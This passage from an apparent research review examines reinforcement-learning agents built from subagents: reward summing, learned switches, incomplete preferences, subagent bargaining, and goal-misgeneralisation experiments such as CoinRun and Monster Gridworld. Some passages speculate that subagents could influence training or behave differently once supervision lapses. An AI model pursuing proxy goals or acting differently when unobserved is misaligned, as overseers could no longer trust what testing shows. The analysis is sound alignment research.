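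If the goals are comparable, scale invariance is the condition to give up. Once a designer has fixed a common unit, making B's rewards ten times larger means that B's goal matters ten times as much, so the agent should respond. Adding Q-values then meets the other four conditions. Russell and Zimdars describe agents of this kind, whose subagents' rewards are parts of one total. Bhat and colleagues contrast these with agents whose subagents have different and possibly conflicting goals, which they consider a more realistic model of real problems. For those agents, nobody has yet decided how much battery charge a delivery is worth, and the Q-values don't determine it.

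### Arbitration as scheduling

Bhat and colleagues instead propose treating arbitration as scheduling. The agent allocates turns to its subagents without assuming that their preferences are comparable. A designer might give the warehouse robot's delivery subagent four steps in every five and its charging subagent the fifth. The trade-off between the goals would then be an explicit share of time that anyone can read and adjust, whereas in a summing agent it is implicit in the sizes of many separate rewards. Bhat and colleagues built many of these ideas into a programming language called A2BL. It supports partial programming, in which a programmer writes the parts of an agent's behaviour known in advance and leaves the rest to learning.

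A fixed share of time is a poor measure of importance, though. The rabbit's wolf-avoiding subagent may need only one step in fifty, but that step has to come when the wolf is close. If the subagent gets every fifth step, most of those turns are wasted, and the next one may still come too late. The schedule has to depend on the state, so something has to decide which subagent acts in each state. Bhat and colleagues argued for a "benevolent dictator", a special module that selects the action, but according to Simpkins and Isbell they did not specify the algorithm it would use.

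### Learning when to hand over control

Arbi-Q, the learned switch that Simpkins and Isbell built, is a way to fill in that missing algorithm. In state s the switch picks a subagent m, and the agent carries out m's preferred action, apart from occasional random exploration. The switch then receives its own reward, r_sw, and picks a subagent m′ for the next state, s′. It updates its estimate of how good it was to choose m by Sarsa:

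Q_sw(s, m) ← Q_sw(s, m) + α [ r_sw + γ Q_sw(s′, m′) − Q_sw(s, m) ]

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. All the subagents learn from the same step as well, each from its own reward, including those that the switch did not pick.

The switch's update doesn't use the subagents' Q-values. Each subagent affects the update only through its highest-valued action, which rescaling doesn't change. In Simpkins's example with the wolf between the rabbit and the food, the switch's value for choosing the food subagent is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, and its value for choosing the wolf-avoider is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, whether the food rewards are 1 or 10.

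This is consistent with the impossibility result. In each state, Arbi-Q makes one subagent the dictator, and the dictator changes with the state. Arrow's theorem applies to each state separately, so it doesn't rule out such changes. But it also doesn't specify which subagent should be the dictator in which state, so the switch has to learn that from its reward.

In the experiment, the food subagent received 1 for eating and −0.1 on every other step, and the wolf-avoider received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for each safe step. Simpkins and Isbell paused learning at regular intervals and measured the average score per step over 1,000 trial runs. Arbi-Q reached scores similar to those of a summing agent with well-matched rewards, and its scores did not drop when they made the wolf-avoider's rewards ten times larger. They published these results as learning curves for one small grid world,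 without a table of final scores.

A later comparison was less favourable. Gupta and colleagues tested Arbi-Q and a summing agent on a version of the rabbit's world, a car-racing task and the Atari game Qbert, with neural networks in place of tables. They also tested their own method, GRACIAS, which learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each subagent in each state and takes the action with the largest weighted sum:

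Q_joint(s, a) = Σⱼ wⱼ(s) Qⱼ(s, a)

A separate learner sets the weights and is rewarded for how well the whole agent performs. GRACIAS acts like Arbi-Q if one weight is 1 and the others are 0, and like a summing agent if all the weights are equal. Each method was trained five times from different random starting points.

| Method | Mismatched reward scales | Comparable reward scales |
|---|---|---|
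| Summing | Settled on worse behaviour | Good in the rabbit's world and the racing task, poor in Qbert |
| Arbi-Q | Slow, and settled on worse behaviour | Slow, and settled on worse behaviour |
| GRACIAS | Good in all three | Good in all three |
| One network trained on the overall reward | Slower, but good in the end | Slower, but good in the end |

For the mismatched column, Gupta and colleagues deliberately chose rewards that made summing do badly. The column therefore shows that a mismatch can make a summing agent perform badly, but not how often this would happen.

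Arbi-Q did badly for a different reason. In this version of the rabbit's world, the predator follows the rabbit almost all the time, so giving the food subagent control is dangerous in any state, and leaving the predator-avoider in control means ignoring the food. The predator-avoider usually rates several safe moves equally. The best policy takes whichever of these moves leads towards food, and an agent can find it by giving the food subagent just enough weight to break the tie. A switch cannot do this, because it has to take one subagent's recommendation without consulting the other. Simpkins and Isbell had acknowledged this limitation, noting that the best action in a state may be one that no subagent would choose.

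Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the original graphs for Arbi-Q and the summing agent use different horizontal scales. They interpret the graphs as showing that Arbi-Q learned orders of magnitude more slowly. Both teams found that reward scale did not affect Arbi-Q, which follows from its design. The claim that Arbi-Q performs about as well as a summing agent has much weaker support.

GRACIAS instead handles differences in reward scale by learning how much weight to give each subagent. If B's rewards are ten times too large, training can compensate by giving B a smaller weight. But if an engineer then replaced B with an otherwise identical subagent whose rewards used a different scale, the old weights would be wrong, and the agent might choose badly until it learned new ones. Arbi-Q would be unaffected, because the new subagent would recommend the same actions.

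### The switch's reward also has to be right

Every learned switch needs a reward that puts all the goals on one scale. The subagents' Q-values cannot provide this comparison, so whoever writes the reward must decide how much each goal counts relative to the others.

Simpkins and Isbell call the goal of their switch "LiveLongProsper", explaining that a rabbit should eat or avoid predators in order to live longer. The reward is 1 for food, 0 for being eaten by the wolf and 0.5 otherwise, so eating gains 0.5 compared with an uneventful step, and being eaten loses 0.5. Over ten steps, a rabbit that eats once and stays safe scores 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and one that eats twice and dies once scores 2 + 0 + 7 × 0.5 = 5.5. Leaving aside the effects of timing, a switch that learned this reward perfectly would accept one death for each extra meal.

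That may be harmless in a game where the rabbit reappears elsewhere after it dies, and the score fits the purpose of comparing algorithms. The same score would be a bad reward for a switch meant to keep something alive. Every part would appear to work, since the food subagent would find food, the wolf-avoider would avoid wolves whenever it had control, and the switch would maximise what its designer rewarded. This is an outer alignment problem in the part of the agent that decides which goal to pursue.

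Simpkins and Isbell admit that it isn't obvious how to write such a reward. They suggest asking what the subagents' goals are for, or thinking of the reward as the score in a video game. The warehouse robot's owner might answer that both delivery and charging serve to get parcels out, and reward the switch for each parcel. A robot trained on single shifts would get no reward for ending a shift with charge left. An owner who noticed this could add a reward for charge at the end of the shift, but would have to decide how many parcels that charge was worth.

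Someone with a satisfactory reward for the whole agent could also use it to train a single network, as Gupta and colleagues did. The single network eventually performed about as well as GRACIAS. Splitting the agent into subagents made learning faster and let them reuse subagents trained elsewhere, but they still had to specify the trade-off between goals.

When one reward sets the trade-off, an engineer can inspect it without reading every subagent's reward function, and other people can write new subagents without adjusting their rewards to fit. But an error in that reward affects every decision about which subagent has control, and correcting it after training has no effect until the switch has learned from the new version. Even if the reward is correct, the switch can still learn the wrong rule, as with the robot that learns to charge when it is dark.

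### Needs measured in the same units

Some summing agents work very well without a learned switch. Dulberg and colleagues compared one with a single network on a task where each agent must keep four internal levels, comparable to food or water in the body, close to a target, or set-point, of 5. Each level starts at 0.5 and is restored by a different resource, and the four resources are concentrated in different corners of a grid. On each step the agent moves in one of four directions, its levels rise by whatever its new position offers, and each level falls by 0.004. Staying at one resource therefore restores one level while the others run down. The agent must learn within a single lifetime of 30,000 steps.

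The reward is the amount by which a step reduces the agent's "drive", a measure of its distance from the set-points. Where dᵢ is the distance of level i from its set-point, the drive is

D = √( d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴ )

The single network learned from the reduction in D. Each of the modular agent's four Q-learners learned from the reduction in dᵢ², the drive for its own level. Both agents had about 1.09 million trainable parameters and the same inputs. Both also used a γ of 0.5, the value at which the single network did best. A γ this low also makes attractors less likely.

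The single network did better the more slowly its random exploration faded out, over as many as 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well as the best single networks, or better, even when its share of random moves dropped to 1% after a single step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each subagent explores for the others by pursuing its own goal. When the food subagent leads the agent to food, for example, the water subagent learns what is there without added random moves.

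Halfway through another set of runs, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither kind of agent had encountered. Across 50 trained agents of each kind, the modular ones kept the other three levels steady, while in the single-network agents those levels drifted and did not clearly recover. The researchers had expected modules to be less sensitive to changes in inputs unrelated to their own needs.

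Part of the modular agent's advantage may also come from keeping the rewards for each need separate. If one level is 1 away from its set-point and all the others are at theirs, the single network earns a reward of 1 for correcting it. Once a disturbance leaves another level stuck at 15 above its set-point, the same correction earns the single network √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, while the modular agent's subagent still earns 1. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) lists this as a general property of rewards like the single network's: a growing deficit in one need can reduce the value of relieving another. The experiment therefore compared two reward functions as well as two architectures.

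*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reports similar advantages in a variety of simulated environments, including some that changed over time. The modular agents explored without outside encouragement, coped better with the changes, and kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew. It attributes the last two results to this built-in exploration and to more efficient internal representations. A subagent with one need has less to represent than a network that must track how everything affects everything else.

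These results are good evidence for separate subagents, but they don't solve the scale problem. In the 2022 experiment, the four needs had the same set-point, starting level, rate of decline and drive formula, so their rewards were comparable from the start. If the designers had measured water in units a tenth of the size, the water level's distance from its set-point would always have been ten times larger. The modular agent's drive squares this distance, so the water subagent's rewards would have been a hundred times larger, and water would have dominated the sum.

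Where the units do match, the drive formula gives the most influence to the subagent with the greatest unmet need, and that influence falls as the need is met. Bringing a level from 4 below its set-point to 3 below gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7, while bringing it from 1 below to the set-point gives only 1. Gupta and colleagues attributed the summing agent's failure in Qbert to its inability to vary the importance of subagents from state to state. A homeostatic agent gets some of that variation from its rewards, without learning any weights. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a learner that reweights the needs might do better still.

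Animals may have a natural common unit for comparing goals. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that connects the drive function to the probability of survival. On that view, being slightly cold and being slightly thirsty are comparable because each affects the chance of dying. A warehouse robot's deliveries and battery charge have no such shared unit, so a designer has to choose one.

The designer needs to choose the set-points as carefully as the units. Suppose the delivery target is 20 parcels per shift, but the robot can manage only five. The fifth parcel reduces the distance from 16 to 15 and earns 256 − 225 = 31, while restoring the last missing unit of charge earns 1. This harmless-looking target gives the delivery subagent 31 times as much weight, and the robot never gets close enough to the target for that weight to shrink.

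## Does a set of subagents have one goal?

A set of subagents need not have one goal, if "one goal" means a single ranking of outcomes that explains everything the agent does. This matters because inner alignment requires a system's goal to match the base objective of its training. If a robot sums its subagents' Q-values, an engineer can compare the total with the training reward. Subagents that act only by agreement may produce no such total, in which case there is no definite goal to compare. The arguments on this question are based almost entirely on proofs and invented examples, not on trained agents.

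### A committee that moves only if no member loses

John Wentworth wrote *Why Subagents?* in response to coherence arguments, according to which a system either maximises a utility function or wastes resources. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the system always prefers the outcome with the higher number. The usual example of waste is an agent with circular preferences. It would pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up with A again and less money. Wentworth argued that an agent can avoid every such circle and still have no utility function, because its preferences may be incomplete.

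Suppose an agent contains one subagent that wants food and one that wants water, and it trades what it has only if neither subagent loses. Write (3,1) for three units of food and one of water. Starting from (1,1), the agent accepts either (3,1) or (1,3), since each gives one subagent more and the other no less. But it won't trade (3,1) for (1,3), because the food subagent would lose two units, or (1,3) for (3,1), because the water subagent would lose two. It also won't trade (1,3) for (4,1), because the water subagent would still lose two units.

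The agent prefers to keep what it has, which is different from considering (3,1) and (1,3) equally good. It prefers (4,1) to (3,1), so if it considered (3,1) and (1,3) equally good, it would also prefer (4,1) to (1,3) and would accept that swap, but it refuses.

The outcome therefore depends on which offer comes first:

| Order of offers | Holding after each offer |
|---|---|
| (3,1), (1,3), (4,1) | (3,1), (3,1), (4,1) |
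| (1,3), (3,1), (4,1) | (1,3), (1,3), (1,3) |

Both rows involve the same subagents, rule and three offers. Someone who saw only the first row might decide that the agent wants food and ignores water, and someone who saw only the second might decide the reverse. Langosco and colleagues test for goal misgeneralisation by asking which reward function best explains a system's path through an environment, but here the answer could change with the order of events.

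A utility function can still fit every swap that the agent accepts. If the score is food plus water, (1,1) scores 2, (3,1) and (1,3) each score 4, and (4,1) scores 5, and the agent never moves to a lower score. Counting water double fits equally well. Wentworth calls these weak utility functions and objects that they imply a hidden preference where the agent has none. The plain sum predicts that the agent will swap (1,3) for (4,1), and counting water double predicts that it will swap (3,1) for (1,3), but the agent makes neither swap.

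This committee is neither a switch nor a combiner, because it never gives one subagent control and never compares a unit of food with a unit of water. Multiplying the food subagent's utilities by ten would change none of its vetoes. The committee meets all five conditions of the impossibility proof that Bhat and colleagues took from Arrow. This is possible because the proof also requires that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. The committee breaks this rule with (3,1), (1,3) and (4,1).

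Wentworth also argues the converse, that some committee with vetoes can produce any preferences without circles over a finite set of outcomes. Each member scores every outcome, and the agent prefers B to A exactly when B scores higher for at least one member and lower for none. The smallest number of members that works is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the food-and-water case. If the agent's choices depend on its history, one first splits each state by how the agent got there. Someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia, has no circular preferences once "New York, from Philadelphia" counts as a separate state.

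A commenter worried that this proves too little about real subagents, since people who say a mind contains subagents usually mean more than that it has incomplete, non-circular preferences. Wentworth agreed that a system can behave like a committee without being built as one. He conjectured that evolution would seldom produce the behaviour without the structure, because most changes to a design with no subagents would make it less efficient. Nobody has tested the conjecture, and no study has found a full set of subagents in an ordinary trained network.

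The argument also covers only outcomes that are certain. Wentworth called the version with probabilities "a wide-open problem", though Nau had published a related result in 2006, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. Nau removed the assumption of completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, and the remaining axioms gave a set of expected utilities instead of one. Wentworth, however, wants to start from the fact that a system doesn't waste resources rather than from axioms about preferences.

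### Gaining by agreement

Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) credits Nate Soares with the objection that members of such a committee can do better by giving up some of their vetoes in advance. The paper's example is two friends choosing a pizza, but the objection also applies to the food-and-water committee.

Suppose that in 20% of runs the agent holds (3,1) and is offered (1,3), and in the other 80% it holds (1,3) and is offered (4,1). It refuses both swaps, because the food subagent vetoes the first and the water subagent vetoes the second. Before a run begins, each subagent could promise not to use its veto.

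| Agreement | Average food | Average water |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 3.40 | 1.40 |
| Food gives up its veto; water has a 25% chance of losing its own | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| Food gives up its veto; water has a 20% chance of losing its own | 1.48 | 2.68 |

The water subagent would reject the second row, because the swap that hurts it comes up four times as often as the swap that helps it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery at signing that decides whether a veto is removed. If the chance of removal is 25%, the agent ends up with (1,3) as often as it did before, and the only change is that (4,1) replaces (3,1). Any chance between a sixth and a quarter makes both subagents better off on average, and they have to bargain over which chance to use.

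The general argument applies whenever the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between either of them and a third option, C. Wentworth and Lorell call this strong incompleteness. The subagents' agreement sets two probabilities, one for how often the agent starts to accept C in place of A and one for how often it accepts B in place of C. It sets one of them to 1 and adjusts the other to keep C as common as before, so the net effect is that the agent sometimes ends up with B instead of A. Another such agreement is worth making as long as any strong incompleteness remains. Once none remains, the options fall into tiers, with no preference within a tier and a consistent ranking between tiers, and numbering the tiers in order gives a utility function.

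Suppose the lottery removes the water subagent's veto. The agent now ranks (4,1) first, (1,3) second and (3,1) third, as would a combiner that valued a unit of food at between two-thirds of a unit of water and a whole one. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* used a theorem by John Harsanyi to argue that, in general, the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of its subagents' utilities if the completed preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty. The designer of a summing agent has to choose the exchange rate between goals, but here it would come from how often each offer turns up and how well each subagent bargains.

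### Can preferences stay incomplete?

Wentworth and Lorell list several assumptions that could fail. The subagents need similar beliefs about which offers are coming. If the water subagent thought that only 10% of runs started at (3,1), it would accept at most a one-in-nine chance of losing its veto, while the food subagent would still want at least a one-in-six chance. Bets between them might still make a deal possible. The subagents also have to be short-sighted when they trade, never accepting a loss now for a gain later, but far-sighted when they agree to the deal. And if the value of a swap changes as time runs out or new information arrives, they would have to agree on a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

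Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that accept being shut down, rejects the conclusion itself. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, which are strategies that leave it worse off than another it could have followed. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he blames the committee's losses on its short-sighted vetoes, not on its incomplete preferences.

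An agent with the same preferences could plan ahead. It would rule out any sequence of swaps if another available sequence was better for some member and worse for none, and choose arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose it holds (3,1), is offered (1,3), and knows that it will then be offered (4,1) only if it accepts. Refusing would leave it with (3,1) when it could have had (4,1), so it accepts. It may then keep (1,3) or swap it for (4,1). Planning already avoids the waste that an advance agreement would remove, but the agent still doesn't rank (1,3) against (4,1).

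Wentworth replied that agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that a planner can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery and compare lotteries. He added that an agent too short-sighted to notice a missed opportunity has no reason to change its preferences because of it.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or gradient descent could still shape a short-sighted agent based on later results. This version of their argument is the closest to inner alignment. Thornley accepts that training might complete an agent's preferences, but shows that the benefit depends on which opportunities are common. Suppose the agent has to pick (3,1) or (1,3). In half of all runs, picking (1,3) would have led to an offer of (4,1), and in the other half, picking (3,1) would have led to an offer of (1,4). If the agent picks (3,1) with probability p, it misses a strictly better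 outcome in 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 of runs, whatever p is, so training it to always make the same choice would not help. If the first kind of run made up 60% of the total, always picking (1,3) would reduce the misses to 40% of runs.

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that a planning rule much like Thornley's stops an agent from knowingly accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Petersen then asked whether an agent that follows the rule would gradually start to act as though its preferences were complete. For example, suppose a mule can't compare hay with water and sets off towards one of them. An observer can soon predict where it will end up, but in Petersen's view it has not acquired a preference, because it could equally have set off the other way. Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion to the first step,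 after which the agent acts as though its preferences are complete. He thinks safety depends on that later behaviour. His objection seems right for an engineer who has to deal with an agent that has already set off.

Petersen also proved a limit on how complete an agent's preferences can become as it discovers new options, when chance plays no part. Suppose the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The agent's choice then stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, (3,1), (4,1) and (1,3) form two classes, so the agent never comes to prefer (4,1) to (1,3) or the reverse. The limit doesn't cover even the whole food-and-water example, because that also includes (1,1), which the agent ranks below options in both classes.

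Incomplete preferences can survive, but Thornley also concedes that an agent may have no reason to preserve them. An agent normally has a reason to protect its preferences, since changing them would lead it to choose things it now likes less. But if it has no preference between two outcomes, acquiring a preference between them would lead only to choices it doesn't currently mind.

### Goals that bargain

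The agreement in the food-and-water example also needs enforcement. When the agent holds (1,3) and is offered (4,1), a water subagent that has lost its veto would do better to reclaim that veto. In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo puts such bargains at the centre of his account of how an AI's goals change. He treats goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and know enough about their situation to protect themselves.

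According to Ngo, a capable agent has reason to preserve its goals but will also learn that some of them make no sense as they stand. For example, a medieval believer who wanted above all to save his soul might stop believing in souls. Ngo proposes that goals change through bargaining between the existing goals and a general drive to make goals simpler and more systematic. Outside incentives strengthen some bargaining positions and weaken others, but they do not dictate the result. An unsophisticated subagent might keep its influence permanently because it secured an agreement before the others became more capable. The agent's eventual goals would then depend heavily on its initial ones.

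Wentworth and Lorell expect bargaining to end in one utility function. Ngo thinks the subagents might keep separate interests and continue to have a say. He treats a single simple goal as the special case in which the drive to systematise has overwhelming bargaining power. He calls the idea speculative and raises objections to each part of it. Researchers still dispute whether whole AI systems understand their own situation, let alone whether their subagents do. Gradient descent also changes a network regardless of what its subagents agree to, so their bargains would matter only if the agent could influence its training, for example by choosing its own training data. Nothing outside the agent makes the subagents keep their promises, either. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can expect its future self to break the ones it makes now.

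None of this could happen in the rabbit's world, where the food subagent and the wolf-avoider have no model of each other. The theory is about much more capable systems, and Ngo finds it less plausible for low-level subagents than for ones that correspond to broad worldviews.

### Parts and wholes of the same kind

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, looks for mathematics that could describe both such a coalition and its members. He wants it to represent a company and its departments, or a mind and its drives, as the same type of object. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also describe goals that the levels have about each other, such as a company wanting more loyal employees, and cases where the whole gains power at its parts' expense. Kulveit counts a group as an agent when attributing beliefs and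 goals to it helps predict what it does. He has set out these requirements but hasn't provided a theory that meets them.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which Ngo co-wrote, meets the first requirement by treating both the members and the group as probability distributions over outcomes. To combine two members with equal weight, one multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if both members give one outcome 90%, but one gives the other two outcomes 9% and 1% while the other gives them 1% and 9%, the group gives the first outcome about 94% and the other two about 3% each.

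A member's welfare is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to whatever happens. In this example, each member scores −0.36 under its own distribution and −0.32 under the group's, so both gain. Averaging the probabilities, as Wolf and Musolesi's gate does, would give 90%, 5% and 5% and leave both worse off, at −0.45. The paper proves that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. The square-root method has the same limit when two members disagree and there are only two outcomes. Whether subagents can form a group that suits all of them therefore depends on how their probabilities are combined as well as on their goals.

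A commenter asked Kulveit whether the key question was still the alignment of whatever is at the top of the hierarchy. He replied that the top level need not be the powerful one. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a kind of agent made up of students, but it has little power over them. The commenter's objection is sound for an agent whose overall goal is fixed and can override its subagents, such as a combiner with permanent weights. It is much weaker if the overall goal is the current result of a bargain among the subagents, because checking the top level then reveals only the terms they accept at present. *Probabilistic Modeling* gives another reason to examine the subagents, because an agent can benefit from joining a group even when one of its own subagents does not.

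The same commenter doubted that the hierarchy exists and expected the first human-level AI systems to have separate components that don't behave much like agents. If that is right, Kulveit's question about levels would apply to companies and states but not to the inside of a network.

### Will alignment seen once last?

Suppose an engineer watches an agent for a month, and everything it does fits the base objective. If the agent is a committee of subagents with fixed vetoes, the engineer has seen only how it responds to that month's opportunities in the order they came. The same opportunities in a different order could leave the agent permanently in a different state, even if the subagents didn't change. The engineer should therefore repeat the tests in different orders.

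If the subagents can make agreements, the weights on their goals may keep changing until they have finished doing so. The weights will reflect the offers that the subagents expect, which could be the offers common in testing. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the agent eventually has one utility function and no further reason to alter it. The engineer can then compare a stable goal with the base objective, but a bad goal would be just as stable. If Thornley and Petersen are right, a planner's preferences can stay incomplete indefinitely. But the agent may not resist changes that fill the gaps, so good behaviour before a round of training would be weak evidence of its preferences in those gaps afterwards.

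In Ngo's account, behaviour can change even if every subagent keeps its goal, because a change in supervision can alter the subagents' bargaining positions. In his hopeful example, a subagent aligned with humans gains influence because it could warn them about the other subagents, even if it never does. The same reasoning suggests it could lose that influence once the agent works where nobody would hear the warning. On Kulveit's view, the engineer would also have to examine how the whole agent treats its subagents, since an agent that behaves well only by suppressing one of them could behave differently if the suppression failed.

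## When does the agent pursue the wrong goal in new conditions?

An agent can pursue the wrong goal in new conditions if a simpler rule for choosing between goals worked as well as the right one during training. Researchers have produced this failure in small simulated games and found a related one in language models that had to change goals partway through a simulated job. In each experiment, a single network made all the decisions, and the researchers did not locate a switch inside it. Calling the fault a bad switch is therefore an interpretation of the network's behaviour.

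### Collecting shields when the monsters are gone

The closest experiment to a faulty switch is a game that Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld. The agent starts on a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Collecting an apple earns 1 point, and running into a monster without a shield loses 1 point. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect mainly shields while monsters remain and mainly apples once they are gone.

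Shah and colleagues trained one agent on games of 25 steps and tested it on games of 200. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" led to much the same behaviour. In the longer games, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. It partly adjusted, but still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games.

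The short games contained some evidence against the wrong rule. The agent earned points for the apples it ate and none for picking up shields. But following the wrong rule lost the agent very few points in training. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent loses 0.02 points on each step without monsters. If only 2% of steps in a 25-step game are free of monsters, it loses 0.01 points per game on average. In a 200-step game with no monsters for the last 150 steps, it loses 3 points.

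Training on longer games fixed the problem. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200-step games. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. More training on the shorter games probably wouldn't have fixed the problem, because every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps and had stopped improving by then.

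The agent created these new conditions itself by destroying the monsters. Something similar happened in a second game, where an agent earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down. When there were n trees, fewer than the maximum of ten, the probability that a new one would appear on a given step was

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The chance of a tree growing back is about 29% with nine trees left, about 17% with three, and one in a million with none. The agent learned continually, without separate training and test periods. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was competent, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the trees never came back.

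A switch could fail for the same reason. A rule that gives the warehouse robot's delivery subagent control whenever there are parcels may work well while that subagent is slow. If the subagent then becomes fast enough to drain the battery in one uninterrupted run, the same rule will leave the robot stranded, even though the warehouse has not changed.

### Keys, chests and coins

Langosco and colleagues tested an agent that had to balance two subgoals in a maze, collecting keys and opening chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

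In a training maze with three keys and six chests, every key could open a chest, so it made sense to collect them all. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, three of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all six before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen, while a chest remained closed.

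One of these two mistakes reduces reward far more than the other. The agent trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so opening a chest 100 steps late would reduce its value by only about 10%. An agent that spends the run chasing the inventory display never opens the remaining chest. Langosco and colleagues show much lower average reward in the test mazes, but they describe the two mistakes without counting how often each occurs.

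Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys made an easy substitute goal because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. One could also say that the agent had a key-collecting subagent, a chest-opening subagent and a bad rule for switching between them, but it is simpler to say that the agent learned a proxy goal, which doesn't require a switch.

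Their best-known experiment, CoinRun, has only one intended goal. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end kept running there when the coin was elsewhere, and usually ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In CoinRun, the agent's actor, which chose its moves, and its critic, which estimated future reward to help train the actor, learned different wrong goals. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it got that far. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stayed at the wall. An engineer who inspected only the critic would have misjudged where the agent was going.

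### Following an unreliable guide

The agent that followed a misleading guide from one coloured sphere to the next had also learned two behaviours. In training, its guide always visited the spheres in the right order but sometimes disappeared partway through a game. The agent learned to follow the guide when it was present and to repeat the order from memory when it was gone.

In the test, Shah and colleagues kept the guide in the game throughout and had it visit the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following it, and over 100 games scored far worse than an agent acting at random. The agent could have detected the problem, since its inputs included the rewards and penalties it had just received. But the guide had never been wrong in training, so the agent had never needed to learn to stop following a guide that was still present.

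This is slightly better evidence about ordinary training than the monster game, because Shah and colleagues found the failure in an agent that another team had built. They designed most of their other examples to produce a failure, and they say such examples reveal little about how often goals misgeneralise in practice.

A language model made a comparable mistake without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknowns. In every example, the computer asked for the value of each unknown and then gave the answer. Gopher behaved correctly when a new problem had one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. Its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values, but every example also fitted the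 rule "ask something first".

### Is the fault in a switch?

In the monster game, the agent may keep collecting shields after the monsters have gone because a switch keeps selecting a shield-collecting subagent. A single planner with no subagents or switch could also behave this way if it values shields too highly. Suppose the planner chooses the object with the highest value divided by distance, and values shields at 2 and apples at 1. It will choose a shield five steps away over an apple four steps away, because 2/5 is more than 1/4.

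More behavioural tests could narrow down the possibilities. In a game without monsters, an experimenter could place an apple next to the agent and a shield far away. The planner in this example would take the apple, while a switch stuck on shields would send the agent to the shield. But a switch might take distance into account, and a gate that blends two subagents could behave just like the planner. The maze-solving network's behaviour is ambiguous in the same way.

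To confirm that the switch is faulty, researchers would have to find activity inside the network that determines which goal the agent pursues, and show that changing it redirects the agent without damaging its ability to move around. They could then force that activity into its apple-collecting state in a monster-free game, much like overriding the warehouse robot's switch. If the switch is the only fault, the agent should then collect apples about as well as the agent trained on 200-step games. Researchers would also need evidence that the agent has separate apple and shield subagents, rather than one planner with a stored goal.

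The formal test for goal misgeneralisation could miss this fault in an agent that switches between goals. Langosco and colleagues checked the test on invented paths through a 20 × 20 grid. When a path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the traveller was pursuing some goal. When a path wandered at random after an unfamiliar start, the probability was 0.07. But every goal in the test was a single square. An agent that headed efficiently for one square and then for another would match none of those goals well, and the test might classify it as incompetent. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into their framework.

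### Predicting which goal an agent will prefer

An engineer who knows that several goals fit the training data still doesn't know which one the agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from the agent's training history. They trained networks to reach an object, such as a red cross or a black ring, in 8 × 8 mazes. Some agents trained on one object, while others trained on one and then a second. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Some mazes contained a distractor object that gave no reward.

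This produced 298 agents. Brown and Young tested each of them in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of objects from four colours and six shapes. One of the colours and two of the shapes had never belonged to a training goal. They ran each agent 100 times with each pair and recorded which object, if either, it reached first.

They first checked whether an agent's choices fitted a single ranking. They gave each object a score s, and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

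P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

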